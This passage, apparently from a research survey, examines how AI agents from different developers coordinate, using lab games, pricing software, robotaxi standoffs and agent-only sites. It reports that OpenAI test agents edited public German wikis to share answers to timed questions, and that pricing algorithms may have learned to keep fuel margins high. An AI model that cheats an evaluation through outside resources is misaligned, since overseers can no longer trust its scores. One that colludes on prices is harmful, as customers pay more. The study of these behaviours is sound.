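Developers of reinforcement learning agents can agree on a learning rule. Hayler and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models called a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that every developer adds to its agent's prompt. Their hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. To identify such actions, the agent checks whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two players in identical positions could swap roles.

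In the cat-and-dog game, giving text agents the principles worked almost perfectly. All 16 pairings in the small test scored exactly 5 points in every game. Showing the models examples of good coordination in three other games was less reliable, and several pairings still lost points. For programs written by different models, the principles raised the average score from −0.51 to 4.46.

The principles work by making agents cautious, which lowers scores when a pair has time to build a convention. In repeated signalling, both players learn the correct lever after each round. If Alice uses one signal for each lever from the start and Bob declines to guess in the first round, he then learns what her signal meant, and the pair can earn 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5 points. Without the principles, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles,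 both pairs averaged 50 because they revealed the lever in every round.

In this task, the principles raised scores for programs by different models from 25.5 to 36.2, but lowered scores for separate programs by the same model from 76.2 to 40.2. They also lowered mixed scores in symmetric Tiny Hanabi from 9.53 to 7.10. Nearly every program had been using alphabetical order, an arbitrary convention that worked until agents were told to avoid arbitrary conventions.

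Caution can also cause a deadlock. At the bridge, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast that followed the principles avoided most of the collapses, and their average score rose from −150 to −16. But each copy now tended to wait for the other to go first, so the share of failed games rose from 14 to 30 percent.

Hayler and colleagues therefore had a language model repeatedly edit the principles to find better wording. They kept edits that improved scores between separately written programs in the cat-and-dog and bridge tasks. The final text was about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one and included an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible readings by the partner. It worked better than the original for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent and modestly improved scores for programs written by different models. Neither version improved scores in the small Hanabi game.

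These experiments also assume that every developer adopts the same text. A cautious Alice is safe with any Bob who understands the rules. But if Bob is cautious and Alice signals, he declines to guess and the pair gets 0.5, which only limits the loss.

### How often models pick the same thing

Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, which could give them common focal points. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this with 16 models and 301 people, using 12 open questions that asked for answers such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One group could give any valid answer. Another earned a reward for matching a partner they could not communicate with, and a third for differing from their partner. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

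| Pair | Free choice | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Different models matched each other much more often than people did, partly because they have similar habits. They already agreed 37 percent of the time when they had no reason to. But they also adjusted their answers to the task. Models chose the number 1 in 5.8 percent of answers when they were free to name any positive number, and in 78.8 percent when they had to match. The letter E rose from the fifth most common choice to about half of all answers, probably because it is the most common letter in English text.

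The agreement rate is a version of the formula for the ten levers. If one model gives answer r with probability p(r) and the other with probability q(r), they agree with probability Σ p(r)q(r). Two copies of the first model agree with probability Σ p(r)², and two copies of the second with probability Σ q(r)². The average of these two rates minus the rate for the mixed pair is

½ Σ [p(r) − q(r)]²,

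which is never negative. For single choices without communication, mixed pairs must therefore agree less often, on average, than copies do. This costs them points when they have to match, and earns them points when they have to differ. In the matching task, copies succeeded 72 percent of the time and mixed pairs 53 percent. In the differing task, the success rates were 73 and 91 percent, so the usual self-play–cross-play gap was reversed.

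Agents should sometimes choose different answers, so that they divide the work or avoid the same mistake. People were better at this than even pairs of different models, although the models had plenty of answers available. When Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12 percent of the time and different models 4 percent. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, although models that do not write out their reasoning became better at choosing different answers.

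Models differed widely in how they responded to the rewards. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85 percent of the time when rewarded for matching and 12 percent when rewarded for differing. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92 percent of the time when rewarded for matching and 93 percent when rewarded for differing, so they apparently ignored the incentive.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of shared training data, because the researchers did not vary the data the models were trained on. The average for pairs of different models also includes pairs from the same developer, which may be more alike. The answers date from November 2025, when some of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were already old.

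The high agreement here is compatible with the failures in the cat-and-dog game. "Name a positive number" has an answer that stands out to nearly everyone, while "Does the light mean cat or dog?" has two that each seem natural by some line of reasoning. If two models choose between them with equal probability, they agree half the time, and a model that wrongly treats its own answer as the obvious one will not take the safe option.

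### Talking through a maze

All the pairs so far had to coordinate without talking. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) let models talk freely while they solved a maze together. Each model received a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The models could send up to 50 messages in total, and both had to agree on every move. If the shortest route from start to goal has length a, and the pair stops b steps from the goal, its score is (a − b)/a.

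As a control, each model also solved mazes alone with both half-maps. Almost all of the 32 models did worse when working with a copy of themselves. The information and ability were the same in both cases, so the loss came from working together.

Some of the difficulty came from conflicting conventions. Two copies of Grok 3 described squares by coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other the column. Their messages didn't specify the order, and the start and goal lay on the diagonal, where both orders give the same coordinates. The copies then gave conflicting locations for the walls, and one wrongly accepted that a clear square was blocked.

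For pairs from different developers, the table gives the average score, with the model that spoke first on the left.

| First speaker | Grok 3 mini second | Gemini 2.5 Flash second | Claude Sonnet 4 second | GPT-4.1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

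Pairs of copies of the same model averaged 0.67, and mixed pairs averaged 0.74. Most of the difference comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which often got stuck asking its copy to confirm the previous move again. Without Claude, copies averaged 0.74 and mixed pairs 0.75. Once models could talk, having a partner from another developer did not lower these models' scores on average, though it could still lower the scores of weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.36 and 0.39 with copies of themselves, but together they scored 0.32 or 0.28, depending on which spoke first.

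Scores often depended on which model spoke first. Grok 3 mini averaged 0.87 with the other three models when it spoke first and 0.75 when it spoke second. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.77 with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 started, it typically sent its whole map, explained its coordinates and asked about the squares it couldn't see. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague suggestion to move right, and o3 agreed and went on proposing one step at a time, adopting its partner's approach instead of the better one it typically used when it started.

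Davidson and colleagues tested the effect of early messages by swapping models during a conversation. They let o3 write the opening message and then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. This message substantially improved the weaker pair's results, even though o3 had seen only half of the map. When two weak models started and o3 took over from one of them, o3 helped less the longer they had already talked. Because some of these conversations differed only in the opening message, the results are direct evidence of path dependence within a single encounter. The effect involves quality as well as convention, because o3's opening was more useful.

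The researchers also had language models label disagreements in about 2,600 conversations. The odds of any disagreement were 40 percent lower between copies of one model than between comparable different models. But when copies did disagree, the dispute was just as likely as one between different models to be about coordinates or strategy rather than the contents of a square.

Newer models had already closed most of the gap in these small mazes. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99, and their performance barely fell in ten-by-ten mazes. GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 0.82 together when GPT-5 started the conversation, so the stronger model did not fully make up for the weaker one.

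### When models gain by defecting

In the maze, both models had the same goal. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired six models in every combination in four games where each player can gain at the others' expense. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

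When the models played a game only once, they all defected every time. Defecting is the best reply to either choice in a single prisoner's dilemma, so a player doesn't need to predict its partner's choice. The models' low scores were therefore not due to differences in their developers or conventions.

Repeating the game can create more than one equilibrium to select from. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. Continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so each player has to judge which one the partner is playing.

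Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to support cooperation:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet for many rounds and remember what happened.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners but can see how each new partner behaved before.
- **Mediation.** Players may let a trusted third party choose for them, and they know its rules in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players may agree to pay each other depending on what they do.

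Contracts and mediation worked best among capable models. The cooperation that came from repetition deteriorated drastically when partners varied.

The payoffs suggest that a model with access to a mediator or a contract can choose well without knowing its partner's habits. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects for a player who uses it alone. Using the mediator is then at least as good as acting without it, whatever the partner does, and both players get 2 if both use it. A contract can make cooperating strictly better. If a defector has to give a cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 against either choice and defecting earns 1. With repetition or reputation, a model does need to know its partner's habits, because it has to guess whether the partner will forgive a defection and how it will interpret a punishment.

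The models' written reasoning was mostly based on self-interest, so they did not need a shared moral outlook to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues also used the replicator equation to simulate populations in which models that earned more became more common. This selection made cooperation more frequent under the four arrangements.

Contracts and mediators move part of the problem to an earlier stage, because agents from different developers must first accept the same contract or trust the same mediator. Somebody also has to enforce the payments, which the experimenters did in the four games.

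## Observations of deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which agents met and could repeat the same encounter, which they can't do with a petrol market or a public website. Records of deployed systems can still show whether laboratory effects also appear among real customers and rivals. But each record covers a single history, so it is hard to tell whether different starting conditions would have led to a different outcome.

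### Pricing software at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed field evidence on pricing software. It uses petrol prices from across Germany from 2016 to 2018, which were available because stations there have to report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but the researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

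In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tracked how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it responded to a rival. They found the week with the sharpest break in each measure and counted a station as an adopter if at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other. They identified 3,323 adopters among about 16,000 stations, and over half of these switched in the spring or summer of 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in an article of the same title that the final version uses four markers, including how prices respond to crude oil prices and the weather.

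Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so comparing them directly with other stations would be misleading. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand may subsidise software for its stations, and its reasons should have little to do with conditions at any one station.

The table covers postcode areas with exactly two stations. In areas where neither station had adopted, the margin over the wholesale price averaged 8.4 cents per litre.

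| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both, after a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 38 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, although the interval runs from about 10 to 66 percent. Their earlier working paper put the rise at 28 percent, the figure that Bichler and colleagues repeat. Clark and Ershov report a rise of almost 40 percent in markets with two or three stations where all stations adopted it.

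The delay of about a year fits programs that slowly learn to keep prices high, as Q-learning sellers do in simulations. If the programs had simply failed to learn to compete, margins should have been high at first and then fallen. After both stations adopted the programs, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change for price rises. Quick matching makes price cuts less profitable, but response speed was also one of the markers used to identify adoption, so part of this result may follow from the definition.

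Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, but they should do so for stations without rivals too. Stations that were alone in their postcode area showed no clear rise in average margin. This is only weak evidence against the forecasting explanation, because their estimated rise of 0.3 cents (standard error 0.5) is too imprecise to distinguish from the 0.9 cents for stations with rivals.

Another possibility is that both stations in a market bought the same program, and that the supplier's shared data coordinated their prices. The researchers do not know which software any station used. A trade magazine named the Danish firm a2i Systems as a supplier in Germany, but a2i told them it had never been active there. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of the software.

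The study gives good evidence that adoption by both rivals raised margins, but much weaker evidence that their programs learned to collude. It provides almost no evidence about path dependence. Only about 100 two-station markets ended up with two adopters, and the researchers report the average effect, which hides any variation between markets. If some pairs had settled at high margins and others, in similar conditions, at the old level, that variation would hint at more than one stable outcome.

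Other field evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) cites earlier work in which automatic repricing programs led competitors to raise their prices, but finds in its own data that prices may be lower when algorithms set both prices and advertising bids. Margins can also rise as much as they did in Germany without software that learns. In Melbourne, large fuel retailers raised margins by about 30 percent over seven years by coordinating through a private platform for sharing price data, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*.

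### Driverless cars that block each other

In December 2025, a video from San Francisco showed three Waymo robotaxis stuck on a narrow street. Carscoops, citing the local broadcaster ABC7, reports that two of the cars may have touched lightly while one was turning, and that the third detected an obstruction and waited. A Waymo employee eventually arrived and intervened manually. Hoodline (2025) says it is unclear how long the street was blocked.

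Similar cases occurred in 2024. Landymore's *Confused Robotaxis Gather in Droves to Honk at Each Other All Night* reports that Waymo cars in a San Francisco car park honked at one another while trying to park. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes another video, in which two Waymo cars sat behind a delivery van while a third, coming the other way, had stopped, apparently while trying to pass the van.

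In these cases, the cars seem to have failed to break a tie over which should go first. The cases do not show a clash between developers' conventions, because all the cars belonged to one company and may have run the same software. Suppose two identical cars face each other, and at each attempt each car independently moves forward with probability p. Exactly one moves with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the cars need two attempts on average. If they are more cautious and p = 0.05, they need about ten or eleven, and if both always wait, they never get past. Banafa, an AI expert interviewed by California Insider, also blames excessive caution in tight spaces.

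A single company can easily fix a standoff between its own cars. An expert quoted in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* points out that engineers can patch the software on every car in the fleet at once. They could, for example, let the car with the lower serial number go first. A car from another company would not follow that rule unless the two companies had agreed on it. The incidents are not evidence of path dependence, since two identical cars that always wait would block each other whatever had happened before.

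### Language models on shared sites

Agents based on models from several developers meet on Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit on which only AI agents post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents on the site. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month and concluded that the agents converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them.

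Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, found that word meanings were less stable. More than 521 agents in over 80 communities adopted the word "crustafarian" for followers of a religion that agents had founded on the site. But word meanings, measured by the words that appeared nearby, shifted about twice as much from week to week as on Reddit.

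They also checked whether large shifts in a word's meaning tended to follow other large shifts, which they take as a sign that a community's past constrains its present. The correlation was about 0.17 on Moltbook and 0.31 on Reddit. Because Moltbook was only eight weeks old, they compared it with the first eight weeks of a young Reddit forum. The forum's correlation was only 0.08, although it was statistically significant and Moltbook's was not. Moltbook's youth therefore remains a plausible explanation for why its correlation was lower than Reddit's.

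Agents can also behave alike without influencing each other. Moltbook gives its agents instruction files, and *Form Without Function* (2026) criticises two earlier studies for not tracing behaviour back to those files. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether the agents have sustained exchanges. Lin and colleagues could not determine which model most of the agents used, so the record cannot show whether, for example, Claude and Gemini agents began with different habits and later adopted a common one.

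*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 coding sessions from 40,565 public GitHub repositories, with the prompts, the agents' reasoning and every tool they used. Claude models ran 56.4 percent of the sessions and GPT models 17.5 percent, while 25.3 percent have no recorded model. GitHub's Copilot agent carried out nearly all the sessions, whichever model it used, so the models shared much of their surrounding software. The dataset could show whether a GPT session keeps to the file names and test layout that earlier Claude sessions introduced, but Richards and colleagues have not studied this.

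### Two readings of one wiki

The fullest record of agents forming conventions outside a laboratory involves a single developer, OpenAI. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions found that they could edit a few small German wikis and used the pages to share answers. A typical agent was active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards, so conventions could persist only through what was on the pages.

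De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 17 cases in which agents could write the same thing in two ways, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question. They fitted the rule

P = a + (1 − a − b)ρ,

where P is the probability that an agent writes the first form, ρ is that form's share of the uses already on the page, and a and b are the probabilities of writing the first or the second form when the page shows only the other. The sum a + b averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capital letters.

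If agents follow this rule, early events matter most for new terms. If two pages differed only in their first use, "R4" on one and "#4" on the other, the expected share of "R4" after 100 uses would still differ by 68 percentage points with a + b at 0.09, and by 30 points with a + b at 0.28. De Marzo and colleagues therefore conclude that whoever writes first sets the convention for later writers.

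Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, combined the same edits with the wiki's log of page requests and drew more cautious conclusions. Agents proposed four page-naming schemes to one another, and none lasted five hours. The names that did catch on combined a data source, topic, date and question number, all of which were in every agent's task. On one day, three agents independently created pages with nearly identical names. This resembles a focal point supplied by the prompt rather than a convention that depended on who wrote first.

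The evidence on question markers such as "R4" is harder to interpret. Newcomers used a marker 92.4 percent of the time if the page they wrote on already had one, and 36.0 percent of the time if it did not. This difference suggests copying, but copying from the same page cannot explain 249 of the 664 newcomers who used a marker, because their page had none. Of these 249, 40.2 percent had earlier requested another page that contained one, compared with 31.7 percent of newcomers who neither had a marker on their page nor used one. Lütje first took differences of this kind as evidence that the marker spread from page to reader, but later withdrew the claim. A request does not prove that the agent received or used the page, and agents with similar tasks may both visit similar pages and write in similar ways.

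### Copying or a common cause

The disagreement about the wiki reflects a general problem. Copying can leave exactly the same record as a hidden common cause. Suppose a page starts with one "R4" and one "#4", and each newcomer copies an earlier use chosen at random. The probability that the next three uses are "R4", "R4" and "#4", in that order, is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

Now suppose that nobody copies, but each page's task gives every writer there the same probability q of using "R4", with q equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of the same three uses is the average of q²(1 − q), which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Both explanations give every possible sequence the same probability, so no number of such pages could distinguish them. Changing the first entry could, because later entries would tend to change too under copying but not under the common cause.

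De Marzo and colleagues found that when an agent's earlier wording differed from the majority's on a new page, the agent followed the majority 77 percent of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for other forms. This makes it unlikely that each agent simply had its own fixed style, but the page's task could still have influenced every agent that wrote there.

When two neighbouring petrol stations have high margins, their pricing algorithms may have learned from a chance run of high prices, or the stations may share a local advantage that the data do not show. Better statistical analysis of a single history cannot distinguish these explanations unless some outside factor made early events differ between markets.

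### Records that would help

Researchers need to know exactly which model version acted, because otherwise they can mistake a model update for a change of convention. A model's name doesn't always identify its version. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) notes that the default "opus" setting in Anthropic's command-line agent silently switches to whichever Opus version is current. Versions also change quickly. The saved records of one research project, described in *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026), list seven Claude versions between July and October 2026.

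Logs from one side are also incomplete. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the company hosting a model sees the calls to it, but not what the agent then does on other sites. Lütje recommends linking each request to a stable agent identity and recording which text entered the agent's context. These records would show only what an agent had read, so Lütje adds that establishing an effect may require randomizing agents' access to shared material.

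A staggered rollout could test for path dependence. For instance, a fuel company could introduce the same pricing program in a randomly chosen half of its markets six months before the other half. The early difference in margins would show the program's effect, as in the German study. The test for path dependence would come once both halves had used the program long enough for its effect to level off, which in Germany would mean well over a year. If margins still differed between the two groups, the order of adoption would have mattered. Continued adoption alone cannot show this, because a lasting rise in margins may only mean that the program is still running.

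Developers of language models could save the exact model version, the prompts, each agent's memory and the contents of the shared site. They could then rerun events from that point with and without a change to one early message, as researchers can in the laboratory. A replay of a petrol market would have to simulate the customers, but nearly all the writers on the wiki were agents, so a replay could reproduce most of what happened there if OpenAI still has the models and the test environment.

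## Predicting how a mixed population will behave

Before releasing an agent, a developer has no deployment record to study, so it has to forecast how the agent will do among other companies' agents. The easiest partners to test the agent with are copies of itself.

### What tests with copies leave out

Tests with copies show whether an agent can do a task at all, and how one company's agents will get on with each other. They don't show how many other agents share its conventions. Suppose a population consists of frozen agents that each follow one of two conventions, and a share p follows the first. By the formula for the ten levers, two agents picked at random match with probability

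p² + (1 − p)².

If a share p of agents follows one convention and the rest follow another, two randomly paired agents match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.50 at p = 0.5, 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.82 at p = 0.9, even though every agent always matches a copy of itself. The average also combines unequal rates for the two groups. At p = 0.9, agents in the majority match 90 percent of the time and agents in the minority 10 percent.

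A developer could estimate p by sampling other agents, but a small sample gives a very imprecise estimate. If nine out of ten sampled agents follow the first convention, the 95 percent interval for p runs from about 0.55 to almost 1, so the matching rate could be from 51 to 99 percent. If 90 out of 100 do, the range for the matching rate narrows to about 71 to 91 percent.

Tests with copies can also mislead when there is no rival convention. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested models from five developers in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach 120 units, all the players lose their remaining units with a known probability, called the risk. Everyone contributing 2 units per round, an equal split of the target, is an equilibrium when the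 risk is at least 50 percent. Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium at any risk below 100 percent.

The table shows how often groups reached the target, averaged over risks of 10, 50 and 90 percent.

| Model | Six copies | Five copies and one Qwen3-235B | One copy and five Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% | 0% |
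| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% | 3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Claude, Gemini and Grok all had perfect scores with copies of themselves, but a single Qwen agent made most of the Gemini groups fail and none of the Claude or Grok groups. Gemini agents nearly always contributed exactly 2 units per round, which left no margin. Qwen agents usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the pool in a Gemini group ended 2 units short. Claude and Grok agents contributed more than their share, which covered the gap.

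Six copies of Qwen never reached the target in 60 games, so Qwen's habit of skipping the last payment does not work as a convention among copies of itself. The Gemini groups failed because they split the target exactly, which left no margin if any player paid less than its share.

### Counting the untested mixes

Five models can form 5 pairs of copies and 10 mixed pairs. They can form 35 different groups of three: 5 with three copies, 20 with two copies and one other model, and 10 with three different models. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the general count. With m agents to choose from and n interchangeable places, the number of distinct mixes is

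(n + m − 1)! / [n! (m − 1)!].

Adding a sixth model creates 6 untested pairs and 21 untested groups of three. If the new model replaces one of the five instead, 5 of the 15 pairs and 15 of the 35 groups need new tests. When the two roles differ, as they do for Alice and Bob, each mixed pair needs testing with each model in each role.

Five models can form 210 different mixes in groups of six. Huynh and colleagues tested the 55 that contain one or two models, but not the 155 that contain three or more.

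Developers can't safely assume that related models behave alike. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized open models in several games, including Chicken, where each player gains by daring if the other gives way, but both do badly if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 dared in 96 percent of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never dared.

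### From payoffs to market shares

So far the mix of agents has been fixed, but users may switch to whichever agent earns them more. Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a way to study this when nobody can write down the payoffs in advance. Applied to a market for agents, it works as follows:

1. Choose the agents to study, and treat the choice of an agent as a strategy.
2. Run each mix of agents many times and average what the users of each agent earn.
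3. Look for equilibria in the resulting payoff table, where no user gains by switching alone.
4. Choose a rule for how users switch, start it from many different market shares, and record where each start ends. This maps the basins of attraction.

Suppose users' agents meet in random pairs, and tests of models A and B give these average payoffs.

| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
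| User of A earns | 10 | 4 |
| User of B earns | 4 | 8 |

If a share x of users has A and the rest have B, users of A earn 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x on average, and users of B earn 4x + 8(1 − x) = 8 − 4x. These are equal at x = 0.4. If A starts with 45 percent of the market, its users earn 6.7 and users of B earn 6.2, so people gradually switch to A until everybody has it. If A starts with 35 percent, its users earn 6.1 and users of B earn 6.6, so people switch to B instead. A newcomer with A's payoffs and a 10 percent share would therefore lose to B, even though A earns more when each is tested with copies of itself (10 versus 8).

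The boundary is only as accurate as the payoffs used to calculate it. If each of the two mixed payoffs could be wrong by 1 in either direction, the boundary could lie anywhere between 30 and 50 percent. The analyst could forecast that B wins if A starts below 30 percent and that A wins if it starts above 50 percent, but could not predict the result in between.

Real measurements have the same problem. Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in groups of Gemini and Qwen agents. At a 90 percent risk, those payoffs imply that in a large population of both, Gemini users earn more than Qwen users once Gemini's share is above about 12 percent. But only one of the ten groups with three agents of each kind reached the target, and if that group had failed too, the boundary would be about 27 percent.

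Huynh and colleagues simulated a finite population in which agents tend to copy higher-earning ones and new models rarely appear. At a 90 percent risk, Qwen did best in a population of six and Gemini in populations of seven or more. When the whole population is one group, the agent that contributes least always earns most, even if that makes the group miss its target. In a larger population, all-Gemini groups reach the target and earn far more than groups with several Qwen agents. A forecast therefore has to specify whom users compare themselves with.

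In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who could copy the choices of users with higher payoffs, both which model to use and whether to give their agent a selfish or a collective aim. The agents played in groups of 4 or 64, and total payoffs were scored from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best). The groups of 4 ended at 65 in a game about funding a public good, 57 in one about averting a shared risk and 91 in one about harvesting a common resource. The groups of 64 ended at 4, 23 and 15, with mostly selfish agents. Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive", and it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, both of which could keep a real market from reaching the outcome that the payoffs favour.

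A company with a larger market share doesn't always get better payoffs for its clients. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses companies that each choose instructions to maximise their own clients' total payoff. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors −4 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −5. A company with 90 percent of clients tells them to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another. A rival with the other 10 percent tells its clients to defect. The larger company's clients average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3, and the rival's average 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. If users followed these payoffs, they would leave the larger company. In a game that rewards being in the majority, however, the larger company's clients do better.

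### Equilibrium selection risk

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that releasing a capable agent can push a whole system out of one basin of attraction and into that of a worse equilibrium. They define the equilibrium selection risk of a release as

W(old equilibrium) − W(new equilibrium),

where W measures welfare, for example as the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off player. Suppose everybody uses model A from the example above, and 65 percent of users switch to B because it is free for a month. A's share is now 35 percent, which is below the boundary, so the population moves to B and stays there after the offer ends. Each user then earns 8 instead of 10, a risk of 2 per user. Neither model has malfunctioned.

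People, institutions and other algorithms adapt to a new agent. The more the agent exploits their current behavior, the more they gain by changing it. Where several equilibria exist, the timing or scale of a release may determine which one follows, and habits and infrastructure can then make it hard to leave. For example, Trivedi and colleagues imagine booking agents that reserve more tables than their users need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the result is empty tables and people who can't get a reservation.

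The mechanism is sound, and the two-model example is a simple case of it, but the definition has three weaknesses. First, it gives the size of a loss but not its probability, so it cannot be used to rank releases by how dangerous they are. Second, the result can depend on the choice of W. In the bargaining game, moving from contract B (2, 2) to contract A (4, 1) is a gain of 1 if W is the total payoff, but a loss of 1 if W is the payoff of the worse-off agent. Third, the definition compares two equilibria of the same game, but Trivedi and colleagues stress that a new agent changes the game, in which case the old equilibrium may no longer exist.

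They also prove that an agent that performs better on past data can perform worse after release, but the proof assumes that other players adapt in ways that harm the new agent. In a coordination game, the other players may help the agent by learning its convention. As evidence, they cite pricing algorithms, a stock market crash and recommendation systems that increase polarisation. These are examples of harm from interacting systems, but nobody has measured a move between two equilibria in them.

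Trivedi and colleagues argue that society shouldn't wait for clearer evidence, because by then the technology may be too entrenched to correct. That is a reason for care with releases that are hard to reverse, but developers can't use it to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. Trivedi and colleagues recommend tests in which the other agents adapt to the one under test. Whoever designs such a test has to specify how the other agents learn, so the result also depends on that choice.

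### Why outcomes may be more alike

Separate training may produce less variety than we would expect from the ten levers, because models from different developers share many focal points. In the pool game, four of the five models paid close to an equal share at every risk level above zero. Deleting the two phrases in the prompt that hinted at an equal split did not make any model pay less.

Agents with similar habits can still fail together. Gemini agents paid an average of 20 units and Qwen agents about 18, but most groups that mixed them failed. Models can also share a bad habit. Four of the five models kept paying when the risk was zero, so the payments could achieve nothing.

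Developers can also agree on a protocol. The shared principles that Hayler and colleagues wrote made models from different companies choose the same safe option in the cat-and-dog game. Communication can help without such an agreement. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) found that cooperation in a four-player stag hunt rose from 0 to 48.3 percent when language models could send each other one word beforehand.

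Agents may also adapt during use. When Huynh and colleagues put one Gemini, Claude or GPT agent in a group with five generous Grok agents, that agent paid less than an equal share. But Qwen agents skipped the last payment about as often whether or not the group needed it. A forecaster would have to test whether agents adapt in the way a particular group needs.

These arguments are strongest for simple choices with an obvious answer and for agents that can talk before acting. In those cases, a developer might reasonably expect p to be closer to 0.9 than to 0.5, but even at 0.9, nearly one in five random pairs fails to match.

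### Steering a population towards one equilibrium

If the outcome is hard to predict, a platform could try to choose it. The mediators described earlier chose for the players, but a mediator can also influence them with advice or payments. In the stag hunt example, suppose a mediator promises 4 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag then pays 4 whatever the partner does, compared with 3 for hare, so both players learn to hunt stag. Once they do, the mediator no longer has to pay anything.

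Steering players to a chosen equilibrium is harder in games with several moves. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies a mediator who can pay players whose average payoff ends up about as good as that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If the mediator sees each player's whole strategy, including what the player would do in situations that never arise, it can steer them to a chosen equilibrium in which no one randomises, with payments in each round below a fixed limit. If it sees only the moves they actually make, no method with such a limit works in every game.

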